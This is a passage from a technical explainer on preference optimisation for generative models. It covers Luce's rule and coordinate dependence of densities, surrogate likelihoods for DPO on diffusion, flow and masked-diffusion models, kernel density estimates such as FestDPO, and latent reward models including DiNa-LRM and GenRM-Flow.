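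Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method by teaching participants to recognise fish from a fish farm, whose heights followed a bell curve, and then asking which of two fish came from the farm. For the 40 participants they analysed, the average height in the samples was close to the average in training, but the heights usually varied more than they had in training. The researchers suggest that participants misperceived the heights or chose less consistently than Luce's rule predicts. If the choice odds are the ratio of the probabilities raised to a power γ, the chain samples from p_judge^γ instead, so the method cannot separate noise from taste either. In a second experiment, one participant's choices among stick figures with nine adjustable features produced recognisable giraffes, horses, cats and dogs.

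*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) uses a similar idea to adjust a generator. It starts from the reference model's distribution and repeatedly updates it with steps that depend directly on pairwise preferences, so it doesn't need a single score for each output. A chain can settle even if the preferences form a cycle. With the 20–10 cycle, for example, the chain in which the winner stays would spend a third of its time on each answer. The proportions would be the same if the judge were indifferent, so they do not represent the judge's preferences in Luce's sense.

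### A density depends on the coordinates

When outputs are continuous, the value of a density also depends on how one measures them. Suppose a judge compares pictures of a square with sides of between 1 and 2 cm and does not care about its size, so every picture has the same score. Under Luce's rule, the judge's density should therefore be constant, but it could be constant over side length or over area. A density that is constant over side length gives a 50% probability to sides shorter than 1.5 cm, while one that is constant over area gives 42%. The judge's choices provide no reason to prefer either distribution.

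Converting a density from side length a to area a² divides it by 2a, the rate at which area grows with the side. A constant density over side length becomes a density over area that is twice as high for the smallest square as for the largest. Under Luce's rule, the converted density would imply that the judge prefers the smallest square to the largest by 2 to 1, even though the judge is indifferent between them.

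The score does not have this problem because it does not depend on how the picture is measured. The log-ratio of the policy's density to the reference model's density also stays the same, because the conversion divides both densities by 2a, which cancels. The winner-to-loser ratio and the KL divergence are unchanged for the same reason.

A score therefore determines a density only relative to some base distribution:

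p(x) ∝ p_base(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

In DPO, the base is the reference model. In Luce's rule for continuous outputs, β = 1 and the base is uniform in whichever coordinates the researcher uses.

The other methods also need a base. In Sanborn and Griffiths' method, the base depends on how the computer proposes challengers. If the judge were indifferent and steps up and down in side length were equally likely, the chain would settle on a uniform distribution over side length. If the steps were symmetric in area instead, the distribution would be uniform over area. Mikkola and colleagues' method needs evenly spread candidates, so if the candidates are uneven, it first changes the coordinates to spread them evenly. In the new coordinates, the judge's density is p_judge(x) divided by the density of the candidates.

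In Sanborn and Griffiths' analysis of their task, someone deciding which of two fish came from the farm should consider how common each fish's height is there, divided by how common it is elsewhere. They obtained the farm's density alone by assuming that the density elsewhere is roughly equal for both fish. To encourage this assumption, they told participants that ocean fish were equally likely to be any size.

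The base in Luce's rule gives every possible text equal weight, which is why length had such a large effect. DPO uses the reference model as its base. The reference model's probabilities also fall as texts get longer, so much of the length effect cancels in the log-ratio.

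## Direct preference optimisation for generators without a computable likelihood

The Bradley-Terry model needs only a score for each output, and a reward model can score an image without information about how it was generated. But the log-ratios in direct preference optimisation (DPO) require the probability density of each output, which diffusion models can compute only with a great deal of computation and most few-step generators can't compute at all.

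Researchers therefore use surrogate likelihoods. The DPO loss depends on only one combination of the four log-densities, the margin:

m = β [ln p(y₊|x) − ln p_ref(y₊|x) − ln p(y₋|x) + ln p_ref(y₋|x)]

A surrogate can therefore be badly wrong about every density and still give the right margin, as long as its errors cancel.

### Squared errors along the denoising path

A diffusion model generates an image x₀ through a series of progressively less noisy versions, from x_T to x₁. In latent diffusion, all of these, including x₀, are latents. At each step the model draws the next version from a Gaussian distribution, so the density of a complete path is a product of known factors. The density of the image itself is much harder to compute because it is an integral over all the paths that end at that image.

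Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, applies DPO to whole paths. As Lai and colleagues explain, the objective becomes the average score minus beta times the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over paths. The same algebra as before gives each path the score

r(path) = β ln [p(path) / p_ref(path)] + β ln Z

This change is harmless in principle if the score depends only on the finished image, because the optimal distribution over paths then produces each image with the same density as DPO's original optimal policy.

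The judge sees only the finished images, so the loss has to compare the preferred and rejected images by the average score of the paths that could have led to each. Sampling those paths is impractical, because they have to end at a given image and their distribution changes as the policy changes. Diffusion-DPO instead creates paths by adding noise to the finished images. These paths have the right distribution only if the model reverses the noising process perfectly.

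Both models start from the same distribution of pure noise, so the log-ratio of a path is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps. The number of steps, T, is typically 100 to 1,000, which is too many to evaluate for every pair. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) describes a further approximation in Diffusion-DPO, which uses Jensen's inequality. Because −ln σ is convex, the loss at an average margin is never more than the average of the losses. Each training update can therefore use one randomly chosen step, with its log-ratio multiplied by T, to minimise an upper bound on the intended loss.

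This bound can be loose. If half the steps give a margin of 6 and the other half give 0, the loss at the average margin of 3 is 0.049, but the average loss is 0.348. Minimising the bound therefore favours policies that improve evenly across noise levels.

The last step uses the Gaussian formula, in which log-density falls with the squared distance from the mean. Let e(y) be the policy's squared error in predicting the noise added to output y, and e_ref(y) the reference model's error on the same noisy version. In the notation used here, the loss that Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, give for Diffusion-DPO is

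L = −ln σ(w {[e_ref(y₊) − e(y₊)] − [e_ref(y₋) − e(y₋)]})

where w combines beta, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. An output's log-ratio has become the policy's improvement over the reference model at denoising it.

Suppose both models start with an error of 0.20 on each image in a pair. After some training, the policy's error is 0.18 on the preferred image and 0.21 on the rejected one. With a combined weight of 100, the margin is

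100 × [(0.20 − 0.18) − (0.20 − 0.21)] = 3

so the model gives the judge's choice a probability of σ(3), or 95%. Errors of 0.22 and 0.25 would give the same margin, although the policy would then be worse at denoising both images. Likelihood displacement can therefore occur here too.

In principle, the weight should vary with the noise level as it does in the lower bound on the log-density, but Wang and colleagues note that developers often use a constant instead. The average improvement is then no longer a difference between two likelihood bounds, and beta is no longer exactly the weight of the KL penalty.

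Flow models use the same loss with a different error e. A rectified flow model learns nearly straight paths from noise to images. Its network predicts the velocity x_T − x₀ at a point between the noise x_T and the image x₀, and e is the squared error of that prediction.

### How well the denoising surrogate works

Diffusion-DPO has worked in large systems. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied it to their large base models, according to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024).

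Replacing the model's own paths with noised images reduces performance. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) instead runs the sampler backwards from each image to recover a path that the model could have taken. When both methods used a single random step per image, inversion gave consistently better results on two versions of Stable Diffusion.

Another option is to save the starting noise when generating the images. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026) does this for rectified flow models. Both ends of the path are then known, so only the points in between need approximating, which lowers the error. But developers can't use images whose starting noise wasn't saved, which rules out most existing preference datasets.

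Better paths would not fix the problems DPO has even with exact densities. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, trained a small diffusion model on points from eight clusters and labelled four of the clusters as preferred. Diffusion-DPO didn't reach the ideal distribution, and with longer training the model overfitted and suffered mode collapse, in which a generator stops producing some kinds of output. The labels in this experiment are unanimous, so the loss always falls as the margin widens. They propose training only briefly and then amplifying the difference between the trained and original models' predictions during sampling.

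Wang and colleagues limit the margin in the loss itself. They score several images per prompt with a reward model, convert the scores into shares that sum to 1, and subtract the average share from each. A quadratic penalty then gives each image a finite target for its denoising improvement. For two images with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the targets are 0.3/λ and −0.3/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The method did better than several versions of Diffusion-DPO, but it relies on the reward model's scores, as well as its rankings, being meaningful.

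### The density of a single denoising step

The density of one step is exact if the path is known. Suppose the policy and the reference model draw xₜ₋₁ from Gaussians with means μ and μ_ref and the same standard deviation s. The log-ratio of the step is then

ln [p(xₜ₋₁|xₜ) / p_ref(xₜ₋₁|xₜ)] = (|xₜ₋₁ − μ_ref|² − |xₜ₋₁ − μ|²) / (2s²)

For example, suppose a step in one dimension ended at 1.0, the reference model's mean is 0.8, the policy's mean is 0.9 and s is 0.1. The log-ratio is then (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.02 = 1.5, so the policy was about 4.5 times as likely as the reference model to take that step.

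Using this ratio in DPO assumes that the judge's preference for a finished image also applies to each step that led to it. This may be wrong for some steps. A picture can win because of its composition, which forms early, even if later steps spoiled a hand. The calculation also requires a record of the steps that produced the image. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) starts from single-step densities but creates the noisy versions from dataset images, so it again arrives at a difference of squared errors.

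Pairwise sample optimisation (PSO) extends the idea to generators with one to four steps. *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim et al., 2026) describes how PSO treats each step as a Gaussian and adds up the log-ratios along the path, which is practical because the path is short. But many few-step generators turn noise into an image without any random intermediate step, so they have no Gaussian density to evaluate.

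### Likelihood bounds for masked-diffusion language models

Some language models also generate text by diffusion. A masked-diffusion model starts with every token of the reply hidden and reveals the tokens in any order, predicting each from those already visible. The probability of a reply depends on all the possible orders, so the chain rule no longer gives it in a single pass.

These models do have a computable lower bound on the log-probability, which researchers call the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. To estimate it, one picks a random fraction t between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens, and divides by t. The bound B(y) is the average over all values of t and all choices of hidden tokens. DPO then uses the margin

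β [B(y₊) − B_ref(y₊) − B(y₋) + B_ref(y₋)]

In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a masked-diffusion model with 8 billion parameters in this way. Their main concern was noise in the estimates, since it is practical to sample only a few random maskings per reply during training. Noise also biases the loss, because −ln σ is curved. If the true margin is 0 but the estimate is equally likely to be 4 or −4, the average loss is 2.02 instead of 0.69.

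They proved that both the bias and the extra variance of the loss shrink as the variance of the estimated margin falls. They reduced that variance by using more maskings, giving each masking its own value of t, and using the same maskings for the policy and the reference model. The table shows how these choices affected the variance and the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

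| Maskings per reply | Values of t | Same maskings for both models | Variance of margin | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1% |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4% |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8% |
| 8 | 8 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 4 | No | 2,183.7 | 82.0% |

Sharing the maskings reduces the variance by far the most. When both models use the same masking, one that hides hard words lowers both estimates, so most of its effect cancels in the difference. Without sharing, the variance was about 1,000 times higher, yet accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, and the score on the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard rose from 13.9 to 15.6. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate maskings may expose the model to more varied data.

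Training with eight maskings took about eight times as much computation as training with one, but less than 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining. After preference training, the model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 78.6% to 83.3% and its Arena-Hard score from 10.0 to 14.3. A reward model helped select the 350,000 training pairs, and stronger language models wrote some of the replies, so the improvement is not evidence about human preferences in particular. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) uses the same kind of loss, with a beta of 0.1, for models with up to 100 billion parameters.

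### When the errors cancel

More maskings make the estimate of the bound more precise, but they don't bring the bound closer to the true log-probability. Zhu and colleagues argue that this gap is negligible for a well-trained model and that the symmetry of the DPO loss reduces its effect, but their theorems cover only the sampling noise.

Let g(y) be the gap for the policy, so that B(y) = ln p(y) − g(y), and let g_ref(y) be the gap for the reference model. With beta at 1, the surrogate margin exceeds the true one by

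[g_ref(y₊) − g(y₊)] + [g(y₋) − g_ref(y₋)]

The error is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical. It stays at zero if each output has the same gap under both models, even if long replies have larger gaps than short ones. It is also zero if training changes the gap by the same amount for the preferred and rejected outputs.

Training tends to push the two gaps in opposite directions, because it can raise the preferred output's bound by narrowing its gap and lower the rejected output's bound by widening its gap. Both changes increase the surrogate margin without changing either output's probability, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. The preferred output's gap can shrink only to zero, but the rejected output's gap can grow without limit.

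A two-word reply shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the model is equally likely to reveal either word first. The true probability of the reply is the average of its probabilities under the two orders, while the bound is the average of the logarithms of those probabilities. The table shows a rejected reply before and after training.

| | First word first | Second word first | True probability | Log-probability | Bound |
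|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −3.22 | −3.22 |
| After | 0.10 | 0.0004 | 0.0502 | −2.99 | −5.06 |

The rejected reply has become more likely, but its bound has fallen by 1.84. If the preferred reply hasn't changed and beta is 1, the judge's choice has a probability of 86% under the surrogate margin but 44% under the true margin.

Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *DiPOD*, identify this problem in reinforcement learning for diffusion models. As the gap between the bound and the log-probability grows, the training updates drift away from the direction that would improve the policy. The updates are accurate at first because a well-trained model's gap is close to its minimum of zero, where a small change in the weights barely affects it. To narrow the gap, they keep raising the bound on the model's newly generated outputs, which disturbs the distribution as little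 as possible. Training became much more stable and reached higher rewards in mathematics, Sudoku and robot control. They did not test this method with DPO, but DPO also lowers bounds on rejected outputs, so the same risk applies.

Another approach uses an upper bound on the probability of outputs that training should make less likely. *SPG* (2025) illustrates why with its own two-token example. Pushing down a lower bound mostly reduces probabilities that are already small, like the 0.0004 in the table, whereas pushing down an upper bound mostly reduces the large ones, which contribute most to the true probability. However, *DiPOD* points out that this upper bound cannot be computed exactly for diffusion models, so it needs its own approximation.

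Diffusion-DPO for images carries a similar risk. The policy can increase the margin by becoming very bad at denoising the rejected image, which may not make it generate such images less often.

### Density ratios from a discriminator

DPO doesn't need the two densities separately, because only their ratio appears in the loss. A discriminator can estimate this ratio from samples. It is a classifier that receives an output and predicts whether it came from the policy or the reference model. If it sees equally many samples from each, the best possible discriminator gives the policy a probability of

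D(y) = p(y) / [p(y) + p_ref(y)]

so D/(1 − D) equals p/p_ref, and the discriminator's log-odds are the log-ratio. For instance, if D is 0.6 for the preferred output and 0.4 for the rejected one, the log-ratios are 0.405 and −0.405, and with beta at 1 the margin is 0.81.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct*, used this method to train a fast masked-diffusion model to imitate a slower one, alternating between updates to the discriminator and the fast model. To keep training stable, they initialised both from the slower model, began training the discriminator before the fast model, and clipped extreme values. The fast model generated text up to 64 times faster than the slower one. This is evidence that discriminator ratios can guide training, but the task was distillation and involved no preference pairs.

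A discriminator used for DPO would be unreliable when the models differ greatly, because tiny errors in D cause large errors in the log-odds. If the true value is 0.999 and the discriminator outputs 0.99, the log-ratio is 4.6 instead of 6.9. The discriminator may also be unreliable on a preference dataset whose outputs look unlike anything either model produces, because it would not have been trained on such outputs.

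The other difficulty is that a DPO training step requires the gradient of an output's density with respect to the policy's weights. The discriminator estimates the current ratio, but its formula doesn't contain those weights. It can therefore supply the factor 1 − P, which determines how strongly to train on a pair, but not the direction of the update. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by using the log-ratio as a reward for outputs the fast model has just generated.

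### Kernel density estimates from samples

Few-step generators are fast enough to produce fresh samples at every training step. *FestDPO* uses these samples to estimate the densities directly. For each prompt, it generates N outputs and measures how close they are to the output in question:

p̂(y|x) = (1/N) Σ k_h(φ(y), φ(yₙ))

Here φ is a fixed encoder network that turns an output into a list of features, and k_h is a Gaussian with width h, called the bandwidth. An output has a high estimated density if many of the generator's samples have similar features. The method estimates density the same way for the reference model and uses both estimates in the ordinary DPO loss. Because the policy's estimate depends on its samples, gradients can pass through them to the policy's weights. Training moves the samples towards the preferred output and away from the rejected one.

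Lee and colleagues prove that this loss approaches the exact DPO loss under certain conditions. As the number of samples N grows, the bandwidth h must shrink to zero, but slowly enough for N × hᵈ to grow without limit, where d is the number of dimensions. Shrinking h makes the estimate sharper, and shrinking it slowly ensures that enough samples still fall near each point. The densities must also be continuous and positive at the outputs being compared, and extreme losses must be rare enough not to dominate the average (uniform integrability).

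The first test of the method used a one-dimensional reference distribution with two peaks. Simulated judges followed the Bradley-Terry model, so the correct final distribution was known. With 2,048 or 8,192 samples per estimate, four kinds of few-step generator all came very close to it, with a KL divergence of about 0.003.

For images, they used only 12 samples per prompt. They trained two one-step generators, including SDXL-Turbo, on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of about 850,000 choices by users of an image-generation website. Fifteen people then rated images for 80 prompts from 1 to 5, without knowing which method produced each image. DrPO, one of the two methods they compared theirs with, also moves samples towards preferred images and away from rejected ones, but does not use the DPO loss.

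| | Match to the prompt | Looks |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo before training | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| DrPO | 3.70 | 3.16 |
| PSO | 3.77 | 3.29 |
| FestDPO | 4.20 | 3.86 |

All 15 raters gave FestDPO the highest average on both criteria. They were collaborators, lab members and friends of the researchers, so an independent panel would be more convincing. Lee and colleagues also had to adapt PSO and DrPO to a fixed dataset. Both methods normally use fresh samples from the generator, so this change may have put them at a disadvantage.

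The number of samples made little difference. On one set of prompts, the original generator averaged 22.83 on PickScore, a reward model for images. After training with 8, 12 and 24 samples, the averages were 23.06, 23.13 and 23.14. The choice of encoder also made little difference, with averages between 23.07 and 23.17 for the three tested.

The method also worked for proteins, with 64 samples and 128 features. Using 8,000 pairs labelled by a computer program, it raised the share of beta-strand structure from 15% to 30%, while DrPO reached 22%. In a separate experiment, it reduced a measure of how unrealistic the proteins were from 9.3 to 7.4 ångströms, but a protein usually has to score below 2 to count as designable.

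### Why so few samples are enough

These results are surprising because density estimation normally fails in high dimensions. Halving the bandwidth h while keeping N × hᵈ constant requires twice as many samples in one dimension, but 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) times as many in 128 dimensions. With 64 samples, the estimated densities of individual proteins are almost certainly wrong by enormous factors.

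The likely explanation is that the margin can be useful even when the densities are not. *FestDPO* feeds the same random noise to the policy and the reference model, so their samples are identical at the start of training and all the errors cancel. Consider the simplest case, with one sample from each model. If the policy's sample has features z, the reference model's has features z_ref, and the preferred and rejected outputs have features a and b, the margin simplifies to

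m = β (z − z_ref)·(a − b) / h²

The margin measures how far training has moved the sample in the direction from the rejected output to the preferred one. If beta and h are both 1, and the features are 0.5 for the policy's sample, 0 for the reference model's, 1 for the preferred output and −1 for the rejected one, the margin is 1. The formula does not require an accurate density. With several samples and a wide bandwidth, the margin depends in the same way on how far their average has moved, which would explain why 24 samples worked barely better than 12.

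In this formula, beta matters only through the ratio β/h², where h is the bandwidth. The ratio was 8,000 in both protein experiments, although one used a beta of 2,000 with a bandwidth of 0.5 and the other a beta of 20 with a bandwidth of 0.05. A beta of 2,000 would keep an ordinary DPO policy almost identical to the reference model, so beta can't have its usual meaning here.

The method compares images only by their encoder features, so it can't learn a preference between two images with the same features. It also doesn't penalise the policy for departing from the reference model in ways that the encoder ignores.

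Moving samples in a good direction is enough to improve their average quality, but matching DPO's optimal policy also requires keeping the right amount of variety. *FestDPO* shows a close match to that policy in one dimension with thousands of samples, whereas for images and proteins it shows only that the outputs improved.

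## Learning Bradley-Terry scores in a latent space

A reward model avoids the problem of missing densities, and it can read latents instead of pixels. Let z be the latent that an encoder produces from an image, and let s(x, z) be a network's score for that latent given the prompt x. Fitting the network to preference pairs means minimising

L = −ln σ(s(x, z₊) − s(x, z₋))

which is the usual reward model loss with different inputs. The result is a function that gives every point in the latent space a score. It contains no information about how likely a generator is to produce that point. Stretching the coordinates would change a density, but it leaves these scores as they are.

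### What the encoder settles in advance

Developers train the encoder before they fit the score, so the score can only depend on details the encoder keeps. Two images with the same latent always get the same score. If an encoder discards the small lettering on a shop sign, judges might pick a legible sign over a garbled one 90% of the time, but the model will predict 50% however many comparisons it learns from. If a fifth of all pairs differed only in such details, a model that predicted all the remaining choices correctly would still be right only 90% of the time overall, because it could only guess on that fifth.

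This loss affects images from outside the generator, such as those in a public preference dataset. When the generator makes an image, the decoder turns a latent into pixels, so the latent determines every visible detail. A network can still fail to learn which latents decode badly. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, warn that a score on latents may give too little weight to pixel-level faults, which training against the score can then amplify.

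Distance in the latent space also need not match difference in value. Suppose a malformed hand changes one number by 1 in each of 36 cells of a 64 by 64 grid, while slightly warmer lighting changes one number by 0.5 in all 4,096 cells. The hand moves the latent by √36 = 6 units and the lighting moves it by √(4,096 × 0.25) = 32, although most judges would care more about the hand. A score network can learn to give the hand more weight, because its score can change sharply in some directions and barely in others, but only if the comparisons include enough malformed hands. FestDPO has less freedom because it measures closeness with a fixed encoder.

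### The Latent Reward Model

Latents are most useful for scoring images that the generator hasn't finished. The usual approach is to estimate the clean latent from a noisy one, decode it and score the picture, which is very blurred in the early steps. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces the Latent Reward Model, which scores noisy latents with the diffusion model's own denoiser. Pretraining has already taught the denoiser to extract features at every noise level and to relate them to a prompt. One training step works as follows:

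1. The frozen encoder turns both images in a preference pair into latents.
2. The program picks a random noise level and adds that amount of noise to both.
3. The first part of the denoiser processes each noisy latent along with the prompt, and the program averages the resulting features over the picture.
4. The score is a constant times the cosine similarity between these features and the prompt's, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
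5. The Bradley-Terry loss updates the denoiser and the text encoder.

The network processes each latent both with the prompt and with an empty prompt, then amplifies the difference between the two results. This makes the score depend more on whether the image matches the prompt.

Both latents in a pair always have the same noise level, so the arbitrary constant in the scores can differ between noise levels as well as between prompts. A score that rises during generation is therefore no evidence that the image is improving.

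The training data came from Pick-a-Pic v1, which contains 511,840 pairs with a preferred image. With almost no noise, the version based on the generator SDXL matched users' preferences on 67.4% of test pairs. Adding a little noise raised this to 69.3%, probably because the denoiser's features work better on inputs like those it was trained on. PickScore, which takes pixels as input, reached 71.9%.

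### Does the preferred image stay preferred under noise?

The labels describe clean images, but training applies them to noisy ones. A label could be wrong for the noisy pair if a judge chose an image for its fine detail even though the other matched the prompt better. Noise hides fine detail first, so under heavy noise the rejected image might be the better of the two.

The researchers looked for such conflicts using automatic scores. Nearly half of the preferred images had a lower aesthetic score than the rejected ones, and about 40% had a lower score for matching the prompt. Over 70% scored lower on at least one of the two, which is close to the 70% that would be expected if the two scores were unrelated (1 − 0.5 × 0.6). The automatic scores are poor guides to what people like, so many of the apparent conflicts are probably errors in these scores. In test pairs, the image users preferred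 has the higher aesthetic score only 54% of the time and the higher prompt-match score 62% of the time.

The loss also tolerates some real conflicts. At each noise level, it fits the probability that the clean version of an image was preferred, given what remains visible. Suppose layout decides 60% of choices, detail decides the other 40%, and heavy noise leaves only the layout visible. If the images chosen for their detail have the better layout half the time, the preferred image has the better layout in 60% + 20% = 80% of pairs, and the learned score favours better layouts by 4 to 1. If these images always have the worse layout, the learned score still favours better layouts, but only by 1.5 to 1.

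The researchers nevertheless removed most of the conflicting pairs. They kept a pair only if the preferred image did at least as well on two measures of how closely an image matches its prompt, and they tried different limits on how much worse it could look than the other image. The table shows the results of training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each version of the score. GenEval tests whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions.

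| Largest allowed deficit in aesthetic score | Pairs | Aesthetic score | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | – | 5.47 | 42.6 | 20.56 |
| No filtering | 511,840 | 5.77 | 45.7 | 21.49 |
| 0 | 101,573 | 6.39 | 45.8 | 21.61 |
| 0.5 | 168,539 | 5.95 | 48.4 | 21.69 |
| 1 | 201,885 | 5.75 | 48.6 | 21.47 |

They chose a limit of 0.5, which keeps a third of the pairs. The strictest filter produced the best-looking images, while the loosest produced images that matched the prompt most closely, so the developer's choice of filter partly determines what the score measures. The final score represents the users' choices only where three automatic scores roughly agree with those choices.

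### Training on pairs ranked at each step

Latent preference optimisation uses the Latent Reward Model to train the generator. At each generation step, the generator samples four candidates for the next latent from the same noisy latent. The reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a preference pair if their scores differ enough. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the required difference corresponds to a Bradley-Terry probability of 67.5% at the lowest noise level and 75% at the highest. Each pair then goes into a DPO loss that uses the log-ratio of that single step. Ranking candidates at each step avoids the assumption that every step towards a preferred image was a good one.

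The table gives the total computation in hours on an A100 processor, including any reward model training. Step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO) also ranks candidates at each step but decodes them into pixels first.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Latent preference optimisation | 23 | 92 |
| SPO | 80 | 234 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 240 | 2,560 |

The new method was 2.5 to 3.5 times faster than SPO and up to 28 times faster than Diffusion-DPO. The SPO comparison better shows how much time latents save, because both methods used the same 4,000 prompts, while Diffusion-DPO trained on a much larger fixed dataset.

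Training with the new method raised SDXL's GenEval score from 49.4 to 59.3, compared with 57.8 for Diffusion-DPO and 50.5 for SPO. Five experts who rated images for 200 prompts also favoured the new method overall, although its advantage in matching the prompt was small.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the noisiest steps, where the assumption about preference order is most doubtful. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on only the noisiest fifth or so of the process gave a GenEval score of 48.3, almost the same as the 48.4 from training on all of it. Training on the least noisy fifth gave 40.1, which is worse than no training. The researchers attribute this to the early, noisy steps fixing the layout and style, which largely determine the image's quality.

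They also tested whether a learned score carries over to another generator. A reward model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses the same encoder, from 48.6 to 56.0. Training SDXL, which uses a different encoder, with the same reward model lowered its GenEval score from 49.4 to 40.9. The same numbers represent different pictures in the two latent spaces, so a score learned in one has no meaning in the other.

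### DiNa-LRM: uncertainty that grows with noise

The Latent Reward Model uses the same formula at every noise level. Liu and colleagues instead assume that noise makes comparisons less certain. Their model, DiNa-LRM, is a version of Thurstone's:

P(z₊ beats z₋) = Φ([s(x, z₊, t) − s(x, z₋, t)] / √(2v(t)))

v(t) = 2t² + 0.01

where t runs from 0 for a clean latent to 1 for pure noise, and both latents receive the same noise. A score difference of 0.5 means near certainty at t = 0, a probability of 73% at t = 0.4 and 62% at t = 0.8.

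Because the network receives t, it can stretch its scores to compensate for the growing uncertainty, so the formula doesn't force scores at different noise levels onto a common scale. The network partly compensated in a test on 1,000 pairs. The average score gap between preferred and rejected images grew from 0.27 with almost no noise to 1.41 at t = 0.8, but relative to the assumed uncertainty it shrank from 1.9 to 0.9 standard deviations. The growing uncertainty therefore mainly changes how strongly noisy pairs affect training, rather than what the network can represent.

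Liu and colleagues trained DiNa-LRM on about 800,000 pairs from the dataset used to train HPSv3, Ma and colleagues' scoring network. The table shows how often, on average, DiNa-LRM scored the preferred image higher in four test sets.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean latents, constant uncertainty | 64.9% |
| All noise levels, constant uncertainty | 70.7% |
| All noise levels, growing uncertainty | 71.5% |
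| The same, combining three noise levels when scoring | 72.5% |

Exposure to many noise levels mattered most. Letting uncertainty grow added 0.8 points by itself and 2.1 when the model combined three noise levels. HPSv3, which applies a 7-billion-parameter model to pixels, still scored higher, at 74.8%.

The SDXL version of the earlier Latent Reward Model averaged 61.7%, compared with 71.6% for the version of DiNa-LRM built on the same generator. Much of this gap probably comes from the training data. DiNa-LRM led by 21 points on test pairs from its own training dataset, but by half a point on pairs from ImageReward, an older dataset.

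The random noise rarely changed the model's verdict. When Liu and colleagues scored each pair ten times with fresh noise, about 6% of verdicts at t = 0.8 differed from the majority verdict for that pair, compared with 0.3% when there was almost no noise. These figures measure the model's consistency, not its agreement with people.

Training a generator with DiNa-LRM took 51% less peak memory than with HPSv3, mostly because there was no picture to decode. Long training exposed errors in the score. The generator began adding people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any and drifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't specify a style.

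### Latent Reward Registers

Fine-tuning a denoiser to produce scores changes its weights. In *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026) instead freeze the denoiser and add 32 tokens, called registers, to its input. The registers gather information from the image and text features as these pass through the network, but they don't affect those features, so the denoiser's output is unchanged. A small network then turns the registers into scores.

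The registers were trained with DiNa-LRM's version of Thurstone's model, but the rankings came from two reward models, HPSv3 and ImageReward, not people, so the score imitates those models' scores. The test, however, used people's choices on 54,170 pairs from four datasets. Every latent model scored latents at t = 0.8, where a latent is 0.2 times the image plus 0.8 times random noise.

| Model | Input | Average accuracy |
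|---|---|---|
| Latent Reward Model, two versions | Noisy latents | 56.4% and 58.0% |
| DiNa-LRM | Noisy latents | 66.5% |
| Latent Reward Registers | Noisy latents | 68.3% |
| HPSv3 | Clean images | 74.8% |

These results are the most direct evidence on whether noisy latents retain information about preferences. The registers' advantage over guessing on heavily corrupted latents was about three quarters of HPSv3's. Their lead over DiNa-LRM was smaller, and DiNa-LRM did slightly better on one of the four datasets.

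Feng and colleagues say the score preserves the teachers' ranking but is not a calibrated value. Its rank correlation with each teacher was between 0.76 and 0.83 on 800 images. They use only the direction in which the score increases fastest, rescaled to a standard length, so the score's units don't matter. Training the generator to follow this direction at each step took 14 to 33 times fewer GPU hours than an online reinforcement learning method to reach the same HPSv3 score. On automatic measures of image quality that neither method had optimised, their method scored better on one generator and reinforcement learning scored better on the other.

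### GenRM-Flow: a reward from the trained generator

DPO's derivation implies that a preference-trained policy already contains a score, namely beta times its log-ratio. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GenRM-Flow*, apply this to video. They train a generator on preference pairs and then use it to score other videos, with the squared error of its velocity predictions as the surrogate likelihood:

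score = β × (reference model's error − trained model's error)

Diffusion-DPO uses the same difference in errors in its loss. The method needs no scoring network and can compute the error at any noise level.

Forty annotators compared the motion in videos from ten generators. After removing ties and pairs with low agreement, Fu and colleagues had 84,597 preference pairs. They measured accuracy on 4,800 held-out pairs for models including PAVRM, which trains a separate scoring network on a frozen generator's features, and VideoAlign, which trains a vision-language model on the decoded video.

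| Method | Generator with 1.3 billion parameters | Generator with 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PAVRM | 76.1% | 82.6% |
| GenRM-Flow | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GenRM-Flow, noisiest fifth only | 81.0% | 84.6% |

VideoAlign, which doesn't use either generator, scored 78.3%. All three methods learned from the same pairs, so the comparison is fairer than most. But the average video appears in about 3.5 pairs, and Fu and colleagues chose the test pairs at random, so many test videos probably also appeared in training. That may favour GenRM-Flow in particular. Its training lowers the error on preferred videos, so a video that won in the training data could score highly because the generator memorised it.

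The score omits β ln Z(x), which cancels only between videos for the same prompt. Reinforcement learning with the raw scores collapsed within about 250 steps. Fu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the large variation in scale between prompts and noise levels. Training became stable when they generated a group of videos for each prompt and converted the scores into shares that sum to 1:

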